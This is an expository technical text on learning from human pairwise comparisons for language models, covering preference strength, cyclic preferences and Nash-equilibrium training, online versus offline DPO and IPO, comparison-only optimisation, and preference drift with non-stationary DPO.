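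Sun and colleagues apply this to a model that sees a few choices by a new person and predicts that person's next choices without retraining. They claim that even an expressive model cannot adapt correctly from choices alone. But their proof covers only a single simplified attention layer that can only decode its input linearly. In their set-up, enough varied choices do determine the person's preferences, so the failure comes from the layer rather than the data.

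The experiments are more encouraging. In simulations with people unlike those in training, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88%. In a study where 42 people chose between gambles on snacks, response times raised accuracy for new people from 63% to 71% with 16 example choices, and from 58% to 61% with four.

It is doubtful that this carries over to long written answers. ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, makes the weaker assumption that quicker choices reflect stronger preferences within a group of similar judgments, such as those of one annotator. It sorts each group by speed and trains the reward model to give larger margins to the quicker choices. With simulated response times, it matched a Bradley-Terry model while using 61 to 83% as much data. Response times did not help on MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 annotators.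 Those annotators also had to grade and justify their choices, which may have obscured the link between speed and strength of preference.

MultiPref has four judgments of each pair, and ranking pairs by how much these judgments agreed raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. The annotators' own statements of whether a preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could be chance ($p=0.41$). This supports the view that choice frequencies contain usable information about the strength of preferences, at least for predicting other choices. However, the method requires four judgments per pair, and annotators may agree because a difference is obvious, even if it isn't important.

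### Why developers still record winners

Developers know that comparisons discard information, but they accept the loss because scores from people are noisy and hard to calibrate. Asking labellers for dollar amounts reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. On a small set of pairs that several labellers judged, Whitfill and Slocum found a congruence of only about 67%. The labellers didn't have to pay the amounts they stated, though the researchers cite a review of economic studies in which stated and real amounts were not very different. They also divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which corrects for different ideas of what a dollar is worth but erases any real difference in how much people care.

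*GOPO* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that developers shouldn't trust the sizes of a reward model's scores if the model learned from comparisons, and it trains the policy only on the ranks of responses. This avoids relying on sizes that the data may not support, but ranks within a prompt can't show that the medical prompt matters more than the spelling one.

A full return to absolute scores may not be necessary, since annotators could need to record the strength of their preference for only a few pairs. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 result from the voting setting, which found that distortion stays below a constant when each voter is asked for a number of exact values that grows only as $\log^2 S$. They also suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, which works where a coarse measure of success is enough.

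Willingness to pay is also a judgment about a pair. The labeller says how much more one response is worth than the other, not how good either one is, so the amounts determine the differences between scores but still leave their overall level undetermined. A developer can therefore keep the side-by-side format, which people find easier, and still learn how much more the labeller values the winner.

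## Why the objective can move while preferences stay fixed

A label is fixed before training begins, so the cross-entropy loss favours the same response $y^*$ whatever the model currently writes. A comparison needs a second response, and the developer has to choose where it comes from. If it comes from the model being trained, the objective changes as the model changes, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

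### The best response depends on the opponent

Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$. The *win rate* of a policy $\pi$ against a comparison policy $\mu$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats a response from $\mu$:

$$
W(\pi;\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]
$$

A developer can maximise this quantity without fitting any scores, but the best policy may depend on $\mu$. Suppose that A beats B in 80% of judgments, B beats C in 80% and C beats A in 80%, and that a response ties with itself. If the comparison policy gives the three responses with probabilities $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$, their win rates are

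$$
\text{A: } 0.5+0.3(\mu_B-\mu_C), \qquad \text{B: } 0.5+0.3(\mu_C-\mu_A), \qquad \text{C: } 0.5+0.3(\mu_A-\mu_B)
$$

Against a policy that always gives B, the best answer is A. Against a policy that always gives A, it is C.

The best answer can change with the comparison policy even when the preferences contain no cycle. If A beats B and C 60% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time, then B is the better answer against a policy that always gives C, even though A is preferred to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model this can't happen, because a response with a higher score has a higher win rate against every opponent.

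IPO, the method that gives each margin a finite target, maximises the win rate against a fixed $\mu$ minus a KL penalty with weight $\tau$. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write its solution as

$$
\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]\Big)
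$$

With the cycle above, a uniform reference policy and $\tau=0.1$, a dataset whose comparison responses are all B leads to a policy that answers A 95% of the time. If those responses are all A, the policy answers C 95% of the time.

### A policy that no other policy beats

The game formulation avoids the choice of $\mu$ by allowing any opponent. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that their policy wins. Since the two probabilities add up to one, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. If both players use this policy, they are at a *Nash equilibrium*, because neither can gain by switching. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) lists two older names for this policy, the minimax winner and the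 von Neumann winner.

For the symmetric cycle, let the policy give A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its win rates against an opponent that always gives the same response are

$$
\text{against A: } 0.5+0.3(c-b), \qquad \text{against B: } 0.5+0.3(a-c), \qquad \text{against C: } 0.5+0.3(b-a)
$$

All three win rates are at least one half only if $c\ge b$, $a\ge c$ and $b\ge a$, which forces $a=b=c=1/3$. The solution is therefore to pick each response with equal probability. This random policy wins half the time against every policy, including one that always answers A, so nothing beats it. Always answering A lacks this advantage, because C beats it 80% of the time. In the example without a cycle, the solution is to always answer A, since A beats both of the others.

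### Why training can circle

Suppose a developer repeatedly trains a policy to beat its own latest version. In the symmetric cycle, a policy that always answers A is replaced by one that always answers C, then by one that always answers B, and in the third round by one that always answers A again. Each new policy has an 80% win rate against the previous one.

Smaller steps don't fix this. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by $e^{\eta\,p(y\succ\pi)}$, where $p(y\succ\pi)$ is the response's win rate against the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Since the three win rates always sum to 1.5, the product $abc$ changes only through the rescaling. With infinitesimally small steps, the product stays constant and the policy circles the point $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$ forever. With steps of any finite size, the product shrinks. It is largest at that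 point, so the policy spirals outwards. In the small-step case, the average policy over a full circuit gives each response a probability of one third, but a developer who stops training gets only the latest policy.

A penalty for leaving the reference policy pulls the policy back towards it. If the reference policy gives every response equal probability and the steps are small enough, the policy settles for any positive penalty weight $\tau$. But if the developer fully solves the penalised problem in each round, with the previous round's policy as the opponent, a small deviation from one third grows or shrinks by a factor of $0.17/\tau$ per round. The policy therefore settles when $\tau$ is 0.3 but moves away from the solution when $\tau$ is 0.1.

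### Nash learning, online IPO and the regularised game

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. As Calandriello and colleagues describe it, the aim is the equilibrium of a game with a penalty for each player:

$$
J(\pi,\pi')=W(\pi;\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})
$$

At the equilibrium $\pi^*$, $J(\pi^*,\pi')$ is at least one half for every rival $\pi'$. The plain win rate of $\pi^*$ may be below one half against a rival that is further from the reference policy. Suppose there are only two responses, A beats B in 80% of judgments, the reference policy gives each response equal probability, and $\tau$ is 1. The equilibrium then gives A a probability of 57%, and a policy that always answers A beats it 63% of the time.

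The training algorithm for Nash learning, Nash-MD-PG, draws one response from the current policy and the other from a mixture of the current and reference policies. It changes the probability of the first response only. Online IPO, which Calandriello and colleagues introduce, keeps the IPO loss but draws both responses from the current policy, and its gradient acts on both. They prove that it can come to rest only where

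$$
\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y\succ\pi)/\tau\big)
$$

The policy appears on both sides, so it must be the best reply to itself, which makes it the equilibrium of the penalised game. The average gradient also provably points in the same direction as the gradient of *self-play*, in which a policy improves against a copy of itself. The theorems establish where training would stop, but they don't prove that training reaches that point.

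IPO-MD combines the two methods by applying the IPO loss to pairs drawn from the mixture. Its training stops at the same policy as Nash-MD-PG. If $\beta$ is the weight of the reference policy in the mixture, the mixture when training stops is the equilibrium of a game with penalty $\tau/(1-\beta)$. Setting $\beta$ to 0.125 therefore has the same effect on the mixture as raising the penalty $\tau$ by 14%.

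Online DPO has a different solution, which with two responses matches online IPO's only if people prefer each equally often. In the example above, when $\tau$ is 1, DPO gives A a probability of 80% and online IPO gives it 57%. When $\tau$ is 0.1, DPO answers B about once in a million times, and online IPO about once in 21.

Ye and colleagues study the same penalised game and ask how much data a learner needs. Their target is a policy whose worst result against any rival is at most $\varepsilon$ below one half. For a fixed dataset, their algorithm keeps every candidate preference function that fits the data about as well as the best one. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable combination of candidate and rival. With $n$ comparisons and a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall is at most

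$$
4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\,\log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}}
$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of candidates. The *coverage coefficient* $C$ measures how far candidates that agree on the dataset can disagree about the equilibrium policy's contests with its rivals. The theorem assumes that the true preference function is among the candidates and that a computer can solve the game exactly. Ye and colleagues also note that if the payoff is the log-odds of winning and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the game splits into two separate problems, each of them ordinary RLHF.

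### Are human judgments cyclic?

A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's majority choices if and only if those choices are transitive, so no set of scores can represent this group's choices.

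There is little evidence that real judgments of model outputs form such cycles. Xing's test of Chatbot Arena votes found that a single score per model doesn't quite fit the votes, but win rates can fail that test without any cycle of majorities. Xing also warns that pooling votes across prompts and voters can create cyclic patterns by itself. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) also finds that Arena votes depart from a single score per model, using a test that allows the spread of votes to differ between pairs. A different spread changes how lopsided a vote is but not which model wins, so this doesn't produce a cycle of majorities.

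Ye and colleagues cite experiments on human decision-making in general that found intransitive choices. They also used the same comparisons to train a Bradley-Terry reward model and a preference model that reads both responses together and can represent cycles. On the reasoning part of the benchmark RewardBench, the preference model was more accurate with both Gemma-2B (80.7% against 74.2%) and Llama-3-8B (94.8% against 87.8%), while the other categories differed by less than two points. This doesn't show that people's preferences are cyclic, since reading two solutions side by side may make it easier to find the mistake in one of them.

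Chance alone produces many cycles. If a coin toss decides each of the three pairs, the results form a cycle a quarter of the time. A judge with a consistent ranking who gets each pair wrong 20% of the time, independently, produces a cycle in 16% of triples. Language models that serve as judges also produce cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work that found these cycles more common between items of similar quality, which would be expected if many are errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) instead attributes a language model's cycles to switching between several consistent rankings, like those of the three people above.

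Developers who treat cycles as errors may also remove genuine ones. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) filters out judgments that form cycles and acknowledges that this could discard valid preferences if the cycles are genuine. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) corrects or down-weights judgments when they create cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. The cyclic dataset in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) doesn't show whether cycles in people's judgments are genuine, because its cycles were created by switching criteria, for example by ranking one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. None of these papers tests this directly by having many people judge the same three responses to one prompt.

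### Reward models applied to new responses

Even if preferences were perfectly transitive, the objective would still move in practice, because developers usually optimise an estimate of those preferences. A reward model learns from responses that an earlier policy generated. As training changes the policy, it produces responses unlike those people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Ye and colleagues describe such models as "only locally accurate".

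Optimisation makes the reward model's errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose 100 responses are equally good and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The response with the highest score will be overrated by 2.5 points on average. Reward models fitted to ratings of single responses have the same weakness as those fitted to comparisons. DPO has it too, even without a separate reward model, because it trains on fixed pairs of responses that the policy may have stopped giving.

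Ye and colleagues give two indications of how far policies move. In one published RLHF run, responses became on average more than $e^{25}$ times as probable under the trained policy as under the initial one. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of two sizes of Google's Gemma model, having considered using the larger as a source of training data for the smaller. They conclude that the coverage coefficient is probably enormous and that a fixed dataset is unlikely to yield the best policy. These figures only partly support this conclusion. Two policies can give a long response very different probabilities even if they write texts of similar meaning and quality, and a preference model that generalises well could still judge those texts correctly.

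### Fixed pairs and fresh pairs

The usual remedy is to sample new pairs from the current policy. Calandriello and colleagues tested this on summarisation with a 770-million-parameter policy. A 3-billion-parameter preference model, trained on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries, judged each new pair. For both DPO and IPO, the online version clearly outperformed the offline one across a range of penalties. They caution that the set-up strongly favours online methods because the starting policy could already write good summaries.

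The main experiment compared the online methods, using Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. Online IPO beat online DPO 61% of the time, Nash-MD-PG 62% and ordinary reinforcement learning 79%, and was level with IPO-MD (51.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs). The margin over reinforcement learning partly reflects tuning, because the researchers settled on the reinforcement-learning model after trying six penalties for 10,000 steps, then chose each other method's checkpoint, from up to 30,000 steps of training, by how well it did against that model. The result against Nash-MD-PG does not test the theory that the two methods have the same solution, because the best penalty was 1.0 for online IPO and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG.

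In these experiments, "online" training uses new responses from the current policy but no new human judgments. The preference model was trained on a fixed dataset containing summaries of Reddit posts, while the policy was trained on news articles. Sampling from the current policy keeps the training pairs matched to the policy, but the preference model's training data still differs from the responses it evaluates, and only new human judgments can correct that mismatch.

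As a policy improves and its responses become more uniform, fresh pairs may be too alike to yield a clear judgment. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a majority vote needs 11 judgments to be right 95% of the time when the two responses' rewards differ by 1, and about 1,100 when they differ by 0.1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under broad conditions, comparing responses to different prompts raises the expected quality of annotation, because such responses differ more.

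*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) keeps the two responses in each pair different by using an old reply as the rejected response and a new sample from the current policy as the chosen one. The old replies are ones that disappointed users in real conversations with ChatGPT, where users showed dissatisfaction more often than satisfaction (12% against 5%). The table compares DRIFT with SPIN, which rejects the new sample and prefers the fixed response, and with iterative DPO, which samples both responses afresh. It gives scores on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 after two rounds of training on about 4,000 examples.

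| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | Old reply that satisfied the user | Fresh sample | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh sample | Fresh sample | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | Fresh sample | Old reply that disappointed the user | 51.1 | 57.6 |

In a five-round run with the 7B model, SPIN and iterative DPO did best after the first round and then declined. DRIFT rose to 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. SPIN's poor results show that mixing old and fresh responses isn't enough. A model that improves beyond its fixed examples of good replies will have its better answers rejected, but an old reply that annoyed a user remains a reasonable example of what to avoid.

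On AlpacaEval 2, iterative DPO's second round gave the 14B model a win rate of 48.3%, against 46.8% for DRIFT, although Wang and colleagues say DRIFT outperforms both rivals on all metrics. The experiment also doesn't establish that iterative DPO declined because its fresh responses were similar to each other. With these conversation data, no one judged the fresh pairs. The researchers showed the model the user's complaint before it wrote the chosen response, withheld it for the rejected one, and assumed that the chosen response was better, so some pairs may have been in the wrong order. The accompanying theorem that DRIFT's gradient doesn't vanish assumes that a fixed share of the pairs still have small or wrong margins and distinct gradients.

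### Descent from comparisons alone

A separate body of theory asks how well a learner can optimise if it never sees a score or a gradient and can only ask which of two candidates is better. The candidates are usually settings of the parameters $\theta$, and the learner wants to reduce an unknown function $f(\theta)$. It picks a random direction $v$, compares $\theta$ with $\theta+\mu v$ for a small step size $\mu$, and moves towards the winner. For small $\mu$,

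$$
f(\theta+\mu v)-f(\theta)\approx\mu\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot v
$$

so an exact comparison shows whether $v$ points uphill or downhill. If $v$ has a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, then

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f\cdot v)\,v\big]=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\nabla f}{\|\nabla f\|}
$$

Averaging the answers over many directions therefore recovers the direction of the gradient exactly, but not its length. The learner doesn't need the length because it can set its own step size.

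For a smooth function $f$ of $d$ parameters, the learner can reach a point where the gradient's length is at most $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ exact comparisons. Such a point is nearly flat but not necessarily the best, since $f$ need not be convex. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (El Bakkali El Kadi, Bouftini and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Tang and colleagues and notes that classical methods that observe the exact value of $f$ need the same order of evaluations.

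El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues allow for noisy comparisons and assume that $f$ depends on only $k$ combinations of the $d$ parameters, so the number of comparisons needed depends on $k$ rather than $d$. If every comparison is right with a probability of at least $\tfrac12+p$, however close the candidates are, that number is of order $k/(p^2\varepsilon^2)$. A judge who is right 55% of the time therefore needs 100 times as many comparisons as one who is always right.

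A more realistic assumption is that reliability falls towards 50% as the candidates approach equal quality. Near a flat point, the gradient's length is about $\varepsilon$, and the steps must shrink to about $\varepsilon/k$ or the function's curvature would cancel the gain. The two candidates then differ in value by only about $\varepsilon^2/k$, so the learner has to repeat each comparison and take a majority vote. This raises the total number of comparisons to order $k^2/\varepsilon^4$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than the four times as many needed when comparisons are exact.

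That result generously assumes that the judge reports a confidence between −1 and 1 that is usually close to zero when the candidates are nearly equal. Plain votes of "better" or "worse" are always −1 or 1, so they violate this assumption near a tie. The number of votes needed at each step then grows with the inverse square of the difference in value. A rough count gives a total of order $k^3/\varepsilon^6$, so halving $\varepsilon$ would take 64 times as many comparisons.

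If the learner doesn't repeat comparisons, it may stop improving. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, analyse one noisy comparison per step, where randomness affects each candidate's value before the judge compares them. They bound the average length of the gradient after $T$ steps by a term that shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ plus a constant error determined by the noise. Their proof also contains a term, omitted from the stated result, that is proportional to the distance between the candidates. Moving the candidates closer together reduces this term but amplifies the effect of the noise, so the learner can't remove both errors.

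Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, reach a similar limit for reinforcement learning without assuming a logistic curve or any other known link from scores to choices. Their algorithm samples batches of behaviour from the current policy and a slightly altered one, has a judge choose which batch is better on average, and follows the majority of many such votes. Even with unlimited votes and steps, their error bound doesn't fall to zero, because a judge comparing batches of $D$ samples can't reliably distinguish policies that are too similar. The smallest difference a judge can reliably detect shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{D}$, but they note that people may struggle to judge large batches as a whole. Their experiments used simulated judges, so they don't show how large a batch a person can handle.

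Noisy ratings also have to be collected in large numbers near a tie, since the number needed to separate two candidates grows with the inverse square of the difference between them. With comparisons, however, there may be no function $f$ at all. If people's preferences form a cycle, a learner that moves to the winner of each comparison can accept a long series of apparent improvements and return to its starting point.

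## What changing preferences do to a comparison loss

A comparison objective can also shift because people change their minds. Developers may take months or years to collect a preference dataset, and by the end most people may reject a response that most preferred at the start.

### Drift and its look-alikes

Let $p_t(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ at time $t$. *Preference drift* is a change in this probability over time when the prompt, the two responses and the population of judges stay the same.

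A dataset can also appear to drift when nobody's preferences have changed. One cause is random error. If 60% of people always prefer A to B, B will still win a majority of ten judgments about one time in six. Another cause is a change in the pool of annotators. Suppose half of the annotators choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, so that A wins 60% overall. If the second group grows to 80% of the pool, A's share falls to 42%.

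The mix of prompts can change too. This can't affect the win rate for a fixed pair of responses, but it can affect any summary across prompts. If short answers win 70% of comparisons on factual questions and 40% on requests for advice, their overall win rate falls from 64% to 46% when the share of factual questions drops from 80% to 20%.

Whether the developer should follow such a change depends on its cause. The new majority may be the right target if the pool of annotators changed because a different kind of person now uses the model, but it probably isn't if the developer hired a different annotation company.

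### What moves and what stays fixed

Once a dataset is stored, the comparison loss on it is a fixed function of the model's parameters. People can change their minds completely without altering it. The loss that represents their current preferences does change. For one pair of responses with margin $m$, that loss and its minimum are

$$
\mathcal{L}_t(m)=-p_t\log\sigma(m)-(1-p_t)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad m_t^*=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}
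$$

When $p_t$ changes, the best margin changes too. An objective is *non-stationary* if its best solution changes during data collection or training.

Fitting one margin to the whole dataset gives the log-odds of the average $p_t$ over the period. If A won 80% of judgments in the first half and 20% in the second, the average is 50% and the fitted margin is zero. People who had always been indifferent would produce the same margin. Only the dates of the judgments distinguish the two cases, so a dataset without dates can't be corrected.

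Labels and comparisons can both go out of date. An answer that names a country's president becomes wrong after an election, and a reply that earned five stars may later seem stilted. Comparisons also don't show which response's score changed. Suppose A's margin over B falls from 1.39 to −0.85. A may have lost about 2.2 points, B may have gained about 2.2, or both may have moved. If both lost five points, no comparison between them would change. The constant $c(x)$ that comparisons leave undetermined can take a different value at every date.

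Adding more responses doesn't remove this ambiguity. If A does worse than before against B, C and D, but the margins among those three stay the same, the simplest explanation is that people like A less. But the comparisons would look the same if people now liked B, C and D more by equal amounts. Ratings from both dates would distinguish the two explanations, provided people used the rating scale the same way each time.

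### A thousand old judgments and 250 new ones

Suppose annotators compared A with B 1,000 times a few years ago, and A won 80% of the time. In 250 recent judgments, A won only 30%. Pooling them gives A 875 wins out of 1,250, or 70%, and a fitted margin of +0.85. The current margin is −0.85, so the pooled margin has the wrong sign. Training on the pool using DPO with $\beta=0.1$ makes the ratio of A's probability to B's about 23 million times higher than the current margin implies.

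The developer could correct the sign by collecting recent judgments until there are more than 1,500 of them, or by giving each old judgment a weight $w$ below one. With this weighting, A has $800w+75$ wins and B has $200w+175$, so B has more only when $w$ is less than one sixth.

Down-weighting leaves less data to average out random error. The *effective sample size* measures how much is left, as the number of equally weighted judgments that would give about the same precision. It equals the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a weight of 0.1, it is $350^2/260\approx 471$.

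| Weight of each old judgment | A's weighted share | Fitted margin | Effective sample size | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +0.85 | 1,250 | 1.2 points |
| 0.5 | 63% | +0.55 | 1,125 | 1.3 points |
| 1/6 | 50% | 0 | 625 | 1.8 points |
| 0.1 | 44% | −0.23 | 471 | 2.1 points |
| 0 | 30% | −0.85 | 250 | 2.9 points |

In this example the old judgments don't help. Giving them a weight of 0.1 instead of discarding them reduces the standard error by less than one point but leaves A's share 14 points too high. Old judgments are useful when the change in preferences is small. If A had won 78% of the recent judgments instead of 30%, pooling everything would give a typical error of about 2.0 points, compared with 2.6 points for the recent judgments alone. The right weight therefore depends on how much preferences have changed, which the developer usually doesn't know.

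### Non-stationary DPO

Statisticians handle changing scores with a *dynamic Bradley-Terry model*, in which each score is a function of time. They have used it for sports tournaments, where teams get stronger and weaker. Fang and colleagues cite versions going back to 1994. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply it to language models:

$$
P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \text{ at time } t)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,t)-r(x,y_l,t)\big)
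$$

They do not try to reconstruct the whole history of the scores. The goal is a policy for the current time $T$, trained on a stored dataset in which comparison $i$ has a date $t_i$ between 1 and $T-1$. Their method, *non-stationary DPO* (NS-DPO), starts from the usual penalised objective with the score at time $T$. The derivation is then the same as for DPO, and the normalising constant cancels as before. The only change to the loss is a weight that shrinks with age:

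$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{NS}}=-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(m_\theta^{(i)}\big), \qquad 0<\gamma<1
$$

Here $m_\theta^{(i)}$ is the DPO margin for comparison $i$. The newest judgments have a weight of 1, and as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1 the method becomes ordinary DPO. With $\gamma=0.95$, a judgment loses half its weight in about 14 time steps and has less than one sixth left after 35. In the example above, this discount would reverse the sign if all the old judgments were at least 35 steps older than the recent ones.

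The weight shrinks each pair's gradient but doesn't change its direction, so NS-DPO offers no more protection against likelihood displacement than DPO does.

#### The error bound

Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for *log-linear* policies, in which a response's logit is the dot product of a fixed list of $d$ features and a parameter vector $\theta$. Let $\theta_t^*$ be the parameters of the best policy at time $t$. The proof limits how far these can move in total, a quantity known as the *variation budget*:

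$$
\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}^*-\theta_t^*\|\le B_T
$$

The movement can be gradual or happen all at once. Besides this limit, the theorem assumes the following:

- Features, parameters and rewards are bounded, and each optimal policy corresponds to a single parameter vector.
- The reference policy's responses vary in every direction of the feature space, so that no feature goes untested.
- Every time step has at least some minimum number of comparisons and no more than some maximum, so the total $n$ grows in proportion to $T$.
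- The developer knows $B_T$ and uses it to set $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$.

The proof splits the error in the fitted parameters into two parts. The *learning error* comes from having a limited number of noisy judgments, and it grows as $\gamma$ falls and the effective sample shrinks. The *tracking error* comes from judgments that people made when their preferences were different, and it grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This is the same trade-off as in the table of weights. With the stated choice of $\gamma$, the expected reward of the trained policy at time $T$ falls short of the best policy's by at most

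$$
\tilde O\big(d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}\big)
$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Comparable bounds for fixed preferences shrink as $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons when preferences drift, for a given budget, and four times as many when they don't. Son and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis of DPO also reached $n^{-1/4}$ for data in which a known proportion of the labels are wrong.

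The guarantee is most useful when preferences change for a while and then settle. If they keep changing at a steady rate, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound stops shrinking no matter how much data the developer collects. The bound doesn't establish how much change any learner could track. The theorem also treats the features as fixed, but fine-tuning a neural network changes them.

### Tests on simulated drift

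Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO in one artificial environment and on three language-model datasets, creating the drift themselves in every case. The language model was Llama-2-7b-chat, released in 2023, and they trained only a small set of added weights. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs for which the sign of the trained policy's margin matched current preferences.

The artificial environment had 16 possible responses, eight parameters, and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true parameters stayed constant for 33 steps, rotated by a quarter turn over the next 33, and then stayed constant again. NS-DPO kept its accuracy above 80% for values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worst of the methods tested. The total movement in this set-up is about 3.1, so the theorem's recommended $\gamma$ is about 0.94, which is within the range that worked.

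The opinion-survey experiment used survey questions on global issues, with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. The researchers turned these shares into pairwise preferences, so that an answer with 40% support beats one with 20% support two thirds of the time. Preferences in the first 33 steps came from the United States and those in the last 33 from Germany, Japan or Brazil, with a gradual blend in between. The researchers kept only answers on which the two countries' probabilities differed by at least 0.2. NS-DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt, so that the model could in principle learn the trend, didn't meaningfully help.

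The UltraFeedback experiment simulated a sudden change in preferences. Two reward models, PairRM and ArmoRM, stood in for human preferences before and after a switch at step 51, 66 or 81. The researchers varied the share of the 10,000 training pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. When the models disagreed on a large share of pairs and the switch came late, methods that ignore time mostly learned the old preferences and scored up to 20 points lower than NS-DPO, whose accuracy always stayed above 50%.

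The weights explain this result. After a switch at step 81, only 20% of the judgments reflect the new preferences, but with $\gamma=0.95$ those judgments hold about 65% of the total weight. The discount also reduces the effective sample from 10,000 judgments to about 3,850. The smaller effective sample had little visible effect, since NS-DPO still matched DPO when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer and when there was no drift.

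The last dataset came from prompts meant to test harmlessness. One scoring model judged the responses by helpfulness and another by safety, and the simulated public's preferences moved from helpfulness to safety. In the gradual version, helpfulness alone decided the first third of the judgments, weight then shifted steadily to safety, and safety alone decided the last third. (The paper's formula for the middle phase swaps the two weights, apparently a misprint.) NS-DPO was more than 10 points more accurate than DPO. It also did better than DPO when the switch was sudden, and its lead was larger when the switch came later.

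These experiments show that discounting works when preferences change and then stay fixed, as they did in every simulation. They are weaker evidence of how well it would work for a developer who didn't know that history. On the helpful-harmless data, the researchers set $\gamma=1-\log(100)/(100-t_{\text{cp}})$, where $t_{\text{cp}}$ is the step at which preferences changed. For a switch at step 80, $\gamma$ is 0.77, which gives judgments made just before the switch less than a hundredth of their full weight. A developer who knew when the switch happened could delete the older judgments instead. Accuracy on pairs also can't reveal likelihood displacement.

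### Whether real judgments drift

The simulations don't show how much people's judgments actually change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Moral Change or Noise?* by asking participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the sides of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

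On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They did so more often on harder pairs, in which each patient had several advantages. These rates don't establish that preferences drifted, because someone whose probability of choosing patient A stays at 90% will still depart from their usual answer 10% of the time.

One way to tell drift from random error is to check whether disagreement grows with the time between judgments, because drift accumulates and random error does not. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and measured how often the models from two sessions agreed. Agreement fell as the gap between sessions widened, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Most of the instability over two weeks therefore seems to come from something other than steady drift.

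People with less stable preferences were still harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues grouped participants by how consistent their answers and their fitted models were. A Bradley-Terry model trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 points higher, on average, for the 153 least stable people than for the 147 most stable. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session also got worse as the number of later judgments grew, and this decline was clear in three of four tests.

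The choices alone didn't show why people changed. The more stable participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, so a developer should follow their later answers. Or they may have become tired and stopped reading everything, which would make the earlier answers better evidence. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent judgments when a change is a genuine revision, and using methods that tolerate wrong labels when it is noise. They argue that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell which it is. The participants were lay people making hypothetical decisions, and attitudes usually take much longer than two weeks to change.

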